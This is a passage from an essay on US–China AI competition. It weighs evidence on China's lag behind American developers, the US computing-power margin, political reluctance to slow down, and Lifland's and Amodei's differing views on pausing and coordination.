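China might slow down without an agreement. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. They learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already paid to test. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. The argument is strongest for delayed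 releases. Restrictions on research would shrink the American lead, although ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it.

The United States has a further margin in computing power, which Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts at about nine to one. He argues that this advantage will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because more processors will then mean more researchers. The margin would shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, and he considers both possibilities.

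Better estimates may not settle the political question. On a visit to Washington, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian heard several people say the US could slow down once it was further ahead, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that fear of losing to China makes people believe selective evidence that it is catching up, so any lead can seem too small. One way to enlarge the lead is to let AI speed up American research, but the waiting period is meant to restrain that speedup.

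Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but only as far as each side can verify what the other is doing. The hotline does not limit how fast either country develops AI.
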